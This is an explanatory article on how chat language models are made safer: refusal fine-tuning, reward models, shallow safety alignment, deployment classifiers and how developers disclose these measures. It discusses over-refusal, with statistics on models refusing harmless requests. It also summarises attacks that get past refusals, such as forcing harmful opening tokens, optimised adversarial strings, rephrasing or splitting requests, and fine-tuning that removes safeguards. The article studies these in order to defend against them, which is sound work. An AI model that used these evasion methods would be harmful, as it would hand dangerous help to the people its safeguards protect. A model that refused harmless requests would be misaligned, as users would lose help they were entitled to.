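# Safety mitigations in chat language models and how their disclosure is scored

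## From a text predictor to a chat model, and where safety measures are added

A chat language model is a program that answers written requests in ordinary language. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude, from its competitor Anthropic, are well-known products built on such models. The skill that lets a model explain a tax form also lets it explain a poison, so developers add safety mitigations, which are any measures meant to reduce harm from a model. Some change the model itself, and others change the product around it. Developers describe these measures in public documents, and outside groups score those documents for how much they reveal. Whether a measure works is a separate question from whether the public knows enough to judge it, but answering either requires knowing where in the making of a chat model the measure is added.

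### How developers build a chat model

Developers collect text, mostly from the internet, then clean it and remove duplicates. In the first training stage, pretraining, a large network of adjustable numbers (its weights, or parameters) processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every token xₜ in the text. This objective includes no term for a user, a request or a harm. The resulting model, called the base model, continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, since web pages contain both.

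A safety measure at this stage can change what the model learns. For example, a developer may leave virology papers out of the training data because a model trained on them might give better help with harmful biology (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

The recipe for turning a base model into something that follows instructions dates from 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from OpenAI's base model GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT. Their complaint about GPT-3 was that predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". They hired about 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

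1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on a set of about 13,000 prompts with such answers. This is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt in a second set of 33,000. The rankings trained a reward model, which scores answers.
3. Reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts pushed the model towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

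The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Even the largest InstructGPT model's final training run took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues openly acknowledged, though, that the first version was incomplete as a safety measure. When a user asked for something harmful, helpfulness conflicted with harmlessness, and the researchers prioritised helpfulness in training. The models therefore followed most harmful instructions. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size, because it had become better at doing what people asked. The researchers left refusals, in which a model declines all or part of a request, for later work. Developers now train models to refuse during the same stages, through examples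 in the instruction data and through what the rewards favour.

Since 2022, developers have added three stages to the training of chat models. The first is mid-training, which comes before instruction tuning. The second is direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The third is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed rule checks, for example, the answer to a maths problem. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a pipeline with all three, built at the Allen Institute for AI. The pipeline used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for mid-training, followed by a further stage for long documents, then instruction tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Training the larger of the two Olmo 3 models took 56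 days, with about 47 spent on the base model and about nine on everything after it.

The later stages also use more data now than InstructGPT's 13,000 prompts. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) has eight post-training stages, and the first alone uses 9.01 million examples. Safety examples can be a small share of the data. One of Olmo 3's safety sets, CoCoNot, supplied 10,957 of some 2.1 million instruction-tuning examples, according to a breakdown reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Some researchers want to add safety data earlier. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes a method that mixes safety examples with general reasoning examples during mid-training, when the model still learns by predicting text and the volume of data is usually larger.

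The last step is deployment. Users rarely interact with a model alone. Bengio and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and content processing. At this stage, a developer can add safety measures without training the model further. It can screen prompts and answers with safety classifiers, which are separate models or probes that flag harmful text. It can write a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the product places before every conversation. It can also decide who gets an account.

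### Two requests on their way through

Suppose one person asks for step-by-step instructions for making a nerve agent at home, and a nursing student asks how nerve agents stop a patient's breathing and why the drug atropine helps. A crude word filter would treat the two requests alike because they share much of their vocabulary.

A base model has not been trained to refuse, so it will continue either text as well as its training data allows. If the developer removed documents on making chemical weapons, the first person gets a vague or wrong answer. If the developer carelessly removed toxicology chapters too, the student also gets a worse answer, with no refusal to show that anything is missing.

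After instruction tuning of the 2022 kind, the model tries to answer both requests. After training on refusals, it should decline the first and answer the second, but it has learned that boundary from examples, and its refusals can depend more on a request's wording than on its intent. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, report that Meta's Llama-3-8B refused a user who asked for help with a website for "debatable content, with a focus on freedom of speech". *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that most tests of this problem judge each prompt by itself, so they cannot show whether a rewording with the same meaning would change the result. The student may get an answer one day and a refusal the next after changing a few words. The person who wants the weapon can exploit the same weakness by rephrasing the request or splitting the task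 into steps that each look innocent.

Suppose now that both requests go to a deployed product, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, classifiers checked every incoming prompt for three subjects (computer security, chemistry or biology, and the building of AI models) and kept any prompt they flagged from reaching Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged prompts instead. Through the API, the interface by which other companies' software calls the model, a flagged prompt got no answer unless the customer had switched on a fallback.

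If the classifier flags both chemistry questions, the student using the app probably still learns about atropine from Opus 4.8, while a student using a study tool built on the API may get no answer. In the app, the flagged weapon request also goes to Opus 4.8, which may refuse it, depending on its training. If the classifier misses the weapon request, Fable 5 may refuse it because of its own training, and a filter on the answer could also block it. A developer that monitors use can also close the account of someone who keeps asking.

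### The two errors

Things can go wrong in two ways here. Harmful compliance is an answer that gives harmful content to someone who asked for it. Over-refusal is a refusal of a request that is in fact harmless. (A classifier that blocks the student does the same damage, although the model itself never declined anything.) Al Hasan and Biswas define a rate for each:

- over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt)
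- harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful prompt)

The two rates come from different sets of prompts, so neither can stand in for the other. A model that refuses everything scores a perfect zero on harmful compliance and 100 percent on over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas measured both on 21 open-weight models, which are models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Other language models acted as judges and sorted each response into refusal, safe answer or unsafe answer. Five of the results on a benchmark called OR-Bench, rounded to one decimal and ordered from the most over-refusal to the least:

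| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Airavata, a model for Hindi, refused two in five harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen did better than Llama on both measures. Across all 21 models the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, from which Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate is essentially no guide to its vulnerability. That conclusion is a little strong for a sample of 21, which would also fit a true correlation of about 0.4 in either direction. The models are also old, and many are small. The judges agreed well on over-refusal but much less on what counted as harmful compliance, so the right-hand column is less reliable.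 The table is still enough to rule out the idea that more refusal automatically means more safety. For any one model, a stricter threshold may well reduce unsafe answers at the expense of more needless refusals, but a better-trained model can reduce both.

A model can also respond safely without refusing. It can tell the first person what nerve agents do and why the law bans them, but leave out how to make them. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that models under further training complied with risky prompts more often than they produced anything harmful. In the smallest model, compliance rose over five rounds of training while harmfulness fell, so someone counting only refusals would have concluded that the model was getting less safe.

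### In the weights or around them

Mitigations in this pipeline are model-level if their effects remain when the file of weights is copied to another computer. Training data filtering, instruction tuning and reward training are model-level because they all affect the weights. Bengio and colleagues describe such mitigations as "baked into the model parameters". Classifiers, system prompts, account rules and access limits are system-level mitigations, which stay on the developer's servers when the weights are copied.

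Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, but it released them with different safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the public got Fable 5 with the rerouting described above, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted. The September successors kept this split. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) lists Fable 5.1 as generally available and Mythos 5.1 as limited to vetted partners. On questions about chemistry or hacking, the two products differ because of their system-level measures, so a test of one is a poor guide to the other.

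System-level measures are also quicker to change. When Anthropic found that its June models had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, it largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt on its claude.ai website, and said it was working on a training fix for future models. Until that fix arrives, the weakness remains in the weights, and a company that calls the model through the API with its own system prompt would not automatically get the updated prompt.

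Where safety measures are added becomes the central problem once a developer releases a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviews the usual safeguards (identity checks on users, restrictions on inputs and outputs, and oversight of deployment) and finds that all of them depend on the developer controlling the interface between user and model. A developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights, which helps honest users avoid accidents, but anyone can switch it off.

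Safety measures built into a model, such as safety training and data filtering, still apply after someone downloads it. Tse and colleagues write at one point that only safety training does, but their own chapter on training data contradicts this. Safety training is the more fragile of the two. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo it, and ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken it by accident. Tse and colleagues rate data filtering as one of the most durable defences, since nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never learned, but a user can still paste the missing information into the prompt. Developers cannot recall a released model, because copies stay on other people's machines even if a hosting site takes it down.

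The developer's last chance to use system-level controls is therefore before the weights are released. The framework's example is GLM-5.3, a model from Z.AI. This Chinese company co-wrote the framework, so it has an interest in open release looking manageable. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI offered broader access and the API, and it released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

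### A measure that works and a measure on paper

Outsiders learn about most of this from documents that developers publish. A model card sets out a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is usually longer and also covers the safeguards around the model and the reasons for releasing it. A technical report explains how the developer built and tested the model. The Olmo 3 report is unusually full, and the developer released the training data, code and intermediate versions of the model with it. These types of document overlap, and companies do not use the names consistently.

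A good system card reports both kinds of error, refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones, because a low rate of over-refusal would look like good news on its own. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 states that the model rarely over-refused but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

Scoring schemes compare developers' disclosure using transparency indicators, each a defined item of information that the scorer looks for in a developer's documents. The best-known scheme, the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), uses 100 indicators. If an indicator covered whether a developer describes its safety mitigations, a company would earn the point for frankly describing a useless filter but not for having an excellent one that it never mentions.

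The second kind of gap limits research. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested several released chat models, including Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which complied with about 70 percent of clearly harmful requests. Anyone with the model can measure that rate, but the developers had not disclosed their safety data or training procedures, so the researchers could not work out why one model refused and another did not. They turned to base models that they could train themselves.

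A company can describe a safety measure at length without giving outsiders the means to check it. Bengio and colleagues find that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards, and that evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses is limited. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publication alone cannot solve this problem, partly because some relevant details are legitimately confidential. They add that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

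## Fine-tuning on refusals and safe answers

The most direct way to teach a chat model to refuse is to put refusals among the examples it learns from in instruction tuning.

### From a prompt to a training signal

The developer starts with a set of prompts, some plainly harmful, some borderline, and some that only look harmful. A person, or now usually another model, writes the desired answer to each one. That answer may be a refusal with a short reason, full help, or something in between, such as a safe completion, OpenAI's term in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) for an answer that helps as far as safety rules allow. The developer then mixes these pairs into a much larger set of ordinary examples, such as maths, code and chat, so that the model keeps its other skills.

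Training uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but only the answer counts. For a prompt x and an answer y:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, yₜ is the answer's token at position t, and y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before it. The sum is the negative log-likelihood of the answer given the prompt. The formula doesn't distinguish safety examples from other examples, so the model learns to imitate refusals in the same way as any other answer.

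One of the training examples that Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, print is the instruction "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house", paired with a polite refusal. Take a shorter refusal, "I cannot help with breaking into a house", and treat each word as one token. Suppose that before safety training the model gives the first four words these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

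| Word | Probability given what came before | Loss, −log p |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| cannot | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| help | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| with | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The four losses add up to 6.1, and "I cannot" accounts for 87 percent of that. A training step therefore mostly raises the probability of those two words after this prompt and lowers that of openings like "Step 1". The later words need little training because the model can already predict the next word after a phrase like "I cannot help".

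In the contrasting prompt, someone who has lost their keys asks for a step-by-step guide to getting back into their own house. The desired response is a full answer that suggests trying the other doors, ringing whoever holds a spare key, and then calling a locksmith and having proof of address ready. The loss has the same form, but here it raises the probability of a helpful opening. If the training set contained only the burglary prompt, the loss would not penalize a model that refused both requests.

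The way the developer averages the loss also affects how much weight refusals get in training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open-weight models, describes two schemes used in turn. The first averages over all answer tokens in a batch, and the second averages within each conversation and then across conversations. In a batch of one 50-token refusal and one 5,000-token maths solution, the refusal carries about 1 percent of the weight under the first scheme and half under the second. NVIDIA switched because the model had got worse at giving short outputs to long inputs, not because of refusals, but refusals tend to be short too.

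### How many refusals, and mixed with what

In 2023, many popular open models had been instruction-tuned with almost no safety data. For their experiments that year, Bianchi and colleagues took 20,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset and added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. The harmful requests came from Anthropic's published red-teaming data, in which hired workers had tried to draw harmful answers from a model. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to turn the questions into instructions and write safe answers, which they then reviewed by hand. They fine-tuned two sizes of Meta's LLaMA and a Falcon model, and got similar results on all three.

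Without safety examples in the fine-tuning data, 44 of 50 manually reviewed answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness scores began to fall with only 100 added examples and dropped substantially with 500 to 1,000, roughly 2 to 5 percent of the training mix. General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a reading test, LLaMA scored 77.16 with no safety examples and 77.09 with 2,000. But the model with 2,000 also gave exaggerated refusals to more than half of 50 safe prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

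The evidence for the fall in harm comes mostly from two imperfect automatic scorers. One was a model trained partly on the same questions as the safety examples, and it also rated good answers to ordinary instructions as harmful. The other was OpenAI's moderation service, which scored answers learned from an OpenAI model. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and their own blind comparison of answers also supported the fall in harm. Models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse such instructions, so the refusals only partly carried over from one phrasing to the other.

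One possible cause of the needless refusals is the ratio of refusals to ordinary data. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes a version in which the developers raised the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 and left the amount of general data unchanged. General data fell from about 49 percent of the mix to 10.6 percent, and over-refusal nearly doubled, though on a probe of only 34 prompts. The developers then varied only the share of general data, from 10 to 60 percent. Over-refusal kept falling until the share reached 50 percent and rose again at 60, but safety held only up to 30 percent and weakened from 40 percent on.

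The ratio cannot be the whole explanation, because general examples made up 91 percent of the mix that produced Bianchi and colleagues' exaggerated refusals. They suspected that the set lacked harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and later work supports them. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested the extreme case of training only on refusals of adversarial prompts. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the attack success rate (the share of deliberate attempts that succeed in getting harmful output) fell from 11.5 percent to between 2 and 3 percent on one test. Refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5 percent to between 32 and 36 percent, and the model refused about four in five harmless prompts written in the style of an attack.

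*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to training that ties refusal to cues in harmful prompts. Many of these cues are often innocent, such as "inject", "drop" and "execute", which are everyday words in database work. The paper's method extracts such cues from the harmful training set and builds harmless examples around them. Models trained with 248 of these examples balanced safety and over-refusal better than models trained with about 22,000 generic Alpaca examples.

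### Why the opening words change most

In the worked example, nearly all of the loss came from "I cannot". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed that the same imbalance persists in finished models. They gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, and 96.1 percent of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version gave harmful answers 68.6 percent of the time. When they forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", that share fell to 2.1 percent, because the many apologies in a base model's training text are seldom followed by instructions for a crime.

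To see where safety training had changed the model, Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers to both versions and compared their predictions at each position k:

D_KL( p_aligned(· | x, y₍<k₎) ‖ p_base(· | x, y₍<k₎) )

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. It was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Qi and colleagues call the pattern shallow safety alignment. The arithmetic shows why it can look like success. The probability of a harmful answer h is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token:

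p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₍>1₎ | x, h₁)

Training can push the probability that a model starts a harmful answer close to 0 while leaving the probability that it continues after starting close to 1. The full answer is then very unlikely, but the model can still produce it if something gets it past the opening, such as an unlucky random draw or an interface that lets users write the first words of the answer.

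Qi and colleagues attribute this problem to the training examples. People who write training answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse, so the examples don't include refusals that begin partway through an answer. Reinforcement learning doesn't supply them either, because it scores the model's own answers, and by that stage its answers to harmful requests nearly always open with a refusal.

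In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of the intuition behind the worked example. If the base model gives each token after the start of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε, then the gradient of its predictions at those later positions is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. When ε is small, training therefore changes almost nothing there. They checked the assumption on two Llama base models and found that the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, for both refusals and harmful answers. But they describe values around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text, and at ε = 0.5 the bound is C, which is no reduction. The theorem therefore describes an idealised case, and the effect is weaker in real models.

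*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to the structure of the loss. Each early token affects the prediction of every later one, so the weights behind early tokens receive gradient from many terms of the sum. This is probably part of the cause, but if it were the only cause, changing the training examples should not help much, and in practice it helps a great deal.

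### Training past the opening words

Qi and colleagues' main remedy is to write the missing examples. A safety recovery example consists of a harmful prompt x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then a refusal r that breaks in mid-sentence. The text is incoherent, and no human annotator would produce it. The model learns only the refusal part:

L = 0.2 · E[−log p_θ(r | x, h₍≤k₎)] + 0.8 · E[−log p_θ(y′ | x′)]

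The second term covers ordinary prompts x′ with the model's own earlier answers y′, which preserves its everyday behaviour. Half the time k is zero, which gives a normal refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. In the worked example, "I cannot" is a surprising continuation after "Step 1", so the loss is high there and training can change the model's behaviour deep inside the answer.

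The researchers used 256 harmful prompts to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat further. Attack success rates before and after:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer forced to start with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer forced to start with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string of text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Altered sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

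On a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against a reference model fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. The gains were largest on the attack that most resembles the new training data. Nearly one in five of the optimised strings still worked. The researchers would have preferred to build the method into the original safety training, but Meta had not published that pipeline, so they could only apply it afterwards.

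Their other remedy protects the opening tokens during later fine-tuning, which can otherwise remove the model's safeguards. The modified loss multiplies the usual gradient at each position by a weight that shrinks as the new model drifts from the original, with the fastest shrinkage over the first five tokens. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 88.9 percent with the ordinary loss and 4.6 percent with the modified one. The modified loss is useful to a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but it doesn't protect downloaded weights, because whoever runs the training chooses the loss.

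More recently, Lyu and colleagues have argued that depth is the wrong target, because a model can start producing harmful text at any point, even after a long refusal. They extend the recovery idea by inserting harmful fragments at random places in a refusal, picking the one that the current model is most likely to continue, and training the model to return to refusing. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) arranges the training in stages. It measures how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer becomes, as a difference in log-probability. Over positions 20 to 100, the average was 3.3 with the baseline method and 9.0 with the staged one. If these are natural logarithms, such tokens became about 27 times less likely with the baseline and about 8,000 times less likely with staged training, so even "shallow" alignment has some effect at these later positions.

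*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) qualifies this finding. Deep into a harmful answer, a safety-trained model's output looks as if its safety training has stopped working. But when the researchers inserted the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, the model's internal activity at those tokens distinguished harmful from harmless text, and did so more clearly the longer the answer had run. Inserting the tokens could also restore the refusal. The model therefore still carries a usable signal of harm that goes unused in ordinary generation. The fix requires no retraining, but it is a system-level measure because it requires control over how the text is generated.

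Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an early mistake can affect more of what follows. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) found that models given an unsafe opening thought tended to follow it into a harmful answer. It uses reinforcement learning to train models to recover from flawed openings, which are unsafe reasoning for harmful prompts and reasoning that leads to a refusal for harmless ones. The model has to overcome both kinds of error to earn its reward. *Self-ReSET* (2026) replaces these prepared openings with the model's own failures, collected during training, on the grounds that they match the mistakes it actually makes.

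*ShallowDefend* (2026) treats shallowness as normal in current models and tries to use it. Its models first write an assessment of the request, then commit to a decision, then reply. Safety training then changes the whole assessment, most strongly around the decision token, and has little effect after that. The design is meant to remove the single weak point at the start of an answer. However, the paper's own test shows that overwriting the decision can make the reply safer or less safe, so safety still depends heavily on one place in the text.

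### Where the examples come from now

Hired contractors wrote the example answers used to train InstructGPT. By 2023, Bianchi and colleagues were pairing human red-teamers' questions with a model's answers, and large developers have since built pipelines to do this at scale. NVIDIA's Nemotron reports describe the company's pipeline in unusual detail.

The prompts for Nemotron 3 Super come from four existing collections of harmful requests and common jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), plus new model-written prompts that target over-refusal, demographic bias and the copying of copyrighted text. Small classifiers check each prompt for features such as a risk of self-harm or a hidden malicious instruction. The system uses these features and the prompt's labels to pick a response policy: give helpline information, refuse with a brief explanation, or answer the harmless part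 and ignore the rest. A model writes brief reasoning about why the request may be unsafe, then an answer based on that reasoning. A moderation classifier then removes answers it flags as unsafe.

The earlier *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used a simpler method, wrapping unsafe prompts in instructions that encouraged a suitable refusal. The later models mostly add more data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) keeps about 45,000 English safety examples and adds about 15,000 in each of six other languages, for about 135,000 in all. NVIDIA produced the non-English examples by machine translation, translated them back into English and dropped the 10 to 15 percent that no longer matched the original. People checked only the best and worst translations by hand. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) reuses largely the same blend, with extra data on demographic bias and on chemical, biological, radiological,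 nuclear and explosive subjects that have both harmless and harmful uses.

In this pipeline people choose the categories, write the policies and spot-check the results, while models do most of the writing. This saves money and keeps the answers consistent, but it has weaknesses. The last filter catches unsafe answers but lets needless refusals through, because they are safe. Translation adds languages but not the scams or slurs that exist only in those languages. The trained model also copies the teacher's mannerisms. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) used a training set in which 65.2 percent of the answers to borderline prompts closed with some version of "I hope this helps". The resulting model ended 20 percent of its safe answers to jailbreak prompts the same way, while models trained on two other safety sets never did. It had transferred the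 whole structure of an answer (help with the legitimate part, decline the rest, offer an alternative, sign off) from borderline prompts to jailbreak prompts. That was welcome in this case, but bad habits can transfer the same way.

Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives less detail. It lists the kinds of content Google's policies forbid and states that the company applied "train-time mitigations" to bring the models into line with them, but the passage does not give the number or source of the safety examples. Google reports that the models produced few policy violations with all filters switched off, which is evidence that something in the training worked, but outsiders cannot tell what it was.

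In the Olmo 3 report, Ettinger and colleagues describe their safety data in detail. For the smaller of the two reasoning models, they list 89,642 safety prompts from three named public sets, with answers written by DeepSeek R1. These make up 4 percent of about 2.27 million examples, close to the share that worked for Bianchi and colleagues in a mix a hundred times smaller. In a separate trial, adding safety data to a small base mix did not lower the average across nine tests of general ability. They also publish a safety score for each stage of training, and these scores show that supervised fine-tuning left much room for improvement. The larger model scored 64.8 after that stage, 68.8 at its first release, and 83.6 after a much longer run of reinforcement learning.

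## Training for safety with rewards and written rules

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy example answers. In reinforcement learning, which greatly raised Olmo 3's safety score, the model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The quality of the scorer therefore limits the result. In 2022 the usual scorer was a model trained to predict which answers hired raters would like. Since then developers have also used models that check answers against written rules, and some now teach the rules to the chat model itself.

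### From a rater's choice to a change in the weights

A rater sees a prompt x with two answers and picks one. The reward model r gives every answer a number, and its training pushes the number for the chosen answer, y_c, above the number for the rejected one, y_r:

L = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose the rater prefers a refusal to a burglary guide. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model already scores the refusal one point higher than the guide, and 1.31 if it scores the guide one point higher. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores so that their contractors' own answers averaged zero. A high score means that raters would probably prefer the answer to others, but the answer may still be unsafe.

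The chat model then trains to raise a reward with a penalty in it:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives to answer y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning began. Averaged over the model's answers, the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two versions. The penalty is used because the reward model was trained on answers close to those of the starting model, so its scores for very different text are unreliable. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) lists keeping the model's answers close to the text the reward model was trained on as one of the penalty's two main functions.

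In reinforcement learning, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training on example answers, except that the model writes each answer and the reward sets its weight. A well-rewarded refusal acts like a supervised example of that refusal. In practice, developers usually subtract an average reward from each answer's reward, so that answers below the average become less likely.

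A simplified case shows what this does to refusals. Let the model either refuse, with probability p, or comply, and let one adjustable number z set that probability, p = σ(z). Leaving the penalty aside, the average reward rises with z at the rate

p(1 − p) × (r_refuse − r_comply)

At p = 0.5 the first factor is 0.25. At p = 0.01 it is about 0.01, so the push towards refusing is 25 times weaker, because a model that rarely refuses produces few refusals to reward. This is a good reason to fine-tune on written refusals first. The push also fades as p approaches 1, so the rare harmful answers that remain get little correction.

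The penalty determines where training settles. In the same two-option case, the final odds of refusing are the starting odds times exp((r_refuse − r_comply)/β). If a model initially refuses a prompt 10 percent of the time and refusal scores one point higher than compliance, training raises the refusal rate to 45 percent with β = 0.5 and to nearly 100 percent with β = 0.1. The same formula applies when the reward model wrongly scores refusal higher on a harmless prompt, so a small scoring error can make the chat model refuse that prompt almost every time.

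### Llama 2 Chat, a documented case

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes this kind of safety training in more detail than most developers, including Meta, have offered since. It covers the training method but not the safety data.

Meta's annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe behaviour, compared two answers from different versions of the model, and chose the safer. They also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. Meta left out every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. Of the remaining safety pairs, 47 percent had two safe answers, 35 percent had two unsafe answers, and 18 percent had a safe answer preferred to an unsafe one. The pairs with two unsafe answers taught the reward model to rank one unsafe answer above another. Meta collected over 1.4 million pairs in total, including comparisons for helpfulness.

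An answer such as a detailed bomb recipe can be helpful but unsafe, so Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The safety model matched the annotators' choice on 64.5 percent of held-out safety pairs and the helpfulness model on 62.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Most of the errors came from near-ties. When annotators had rated one answer significantly better, the safety model matched their choice 94.3 percent of the time.

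During reinforcement learning, a fixed rule chose between the two scores:

- use the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky, or if the safety score was below 0.15
- use the helpfulness score otherwise

On Meta's safety test set, 89 percent of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55 percent of the unsafe answers. The helpfulness model could therefore score many of the unsafe answers to untagged prompts and reward them for being useful.

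Up to the fourth version, the model learned by rejection sampling, in which it wrote several answers to each prompt and then trained on the one with the highest score. For the final version, Meta added proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in this field, with the drift penalty described above. Meta switched to these methods after only a few thousand supervised safety examples, because by then the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the annotators'.

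Meta also used safety context distillation. It put a preamble such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a risky prompt, collected the answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the preamble. Adding an answer template for the type of risk to the preamble raised safety scores further. The method also made good answers vague and full of generic worries, so Meta kept a distilled answer only where the safety reward model scored it above the original.

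To test whether safety data makes a model less helpful, Meta trained six models on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness samples, adding between none and all of about 100,000 safety samples. With more safety data, the average safety score rose markedly, the worst answers gradually disappeared, and the average helpfulness score stayed level. These results are weaker evidence than they appear because Meta scored the answers with its own reward models and reported average safety scores, which are less informative than the rate of unsafe answers. It is also unclear which training stage the experiment tested, since Meta places the safety data in the reinforcement learning stage but describes two passes of fine-tuning from the base model.

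False refusals increased with more safety data. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, they stayed at about 0.05 percent even with all the safety data. They were far more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". An average over everyday requests can almost completely hide this problem, which affects people whose harmless questions contain words like "bomb".

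### Replacing the rater with rules

A reward model also learns preferences that nobody meant to teach. When OpenAI had annotators rank answers about self-harm, some favoured answers with an American suicide hotline number, which is useless to someone in another country. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* to show why rater instructions are hard to get right and expensive to correct.

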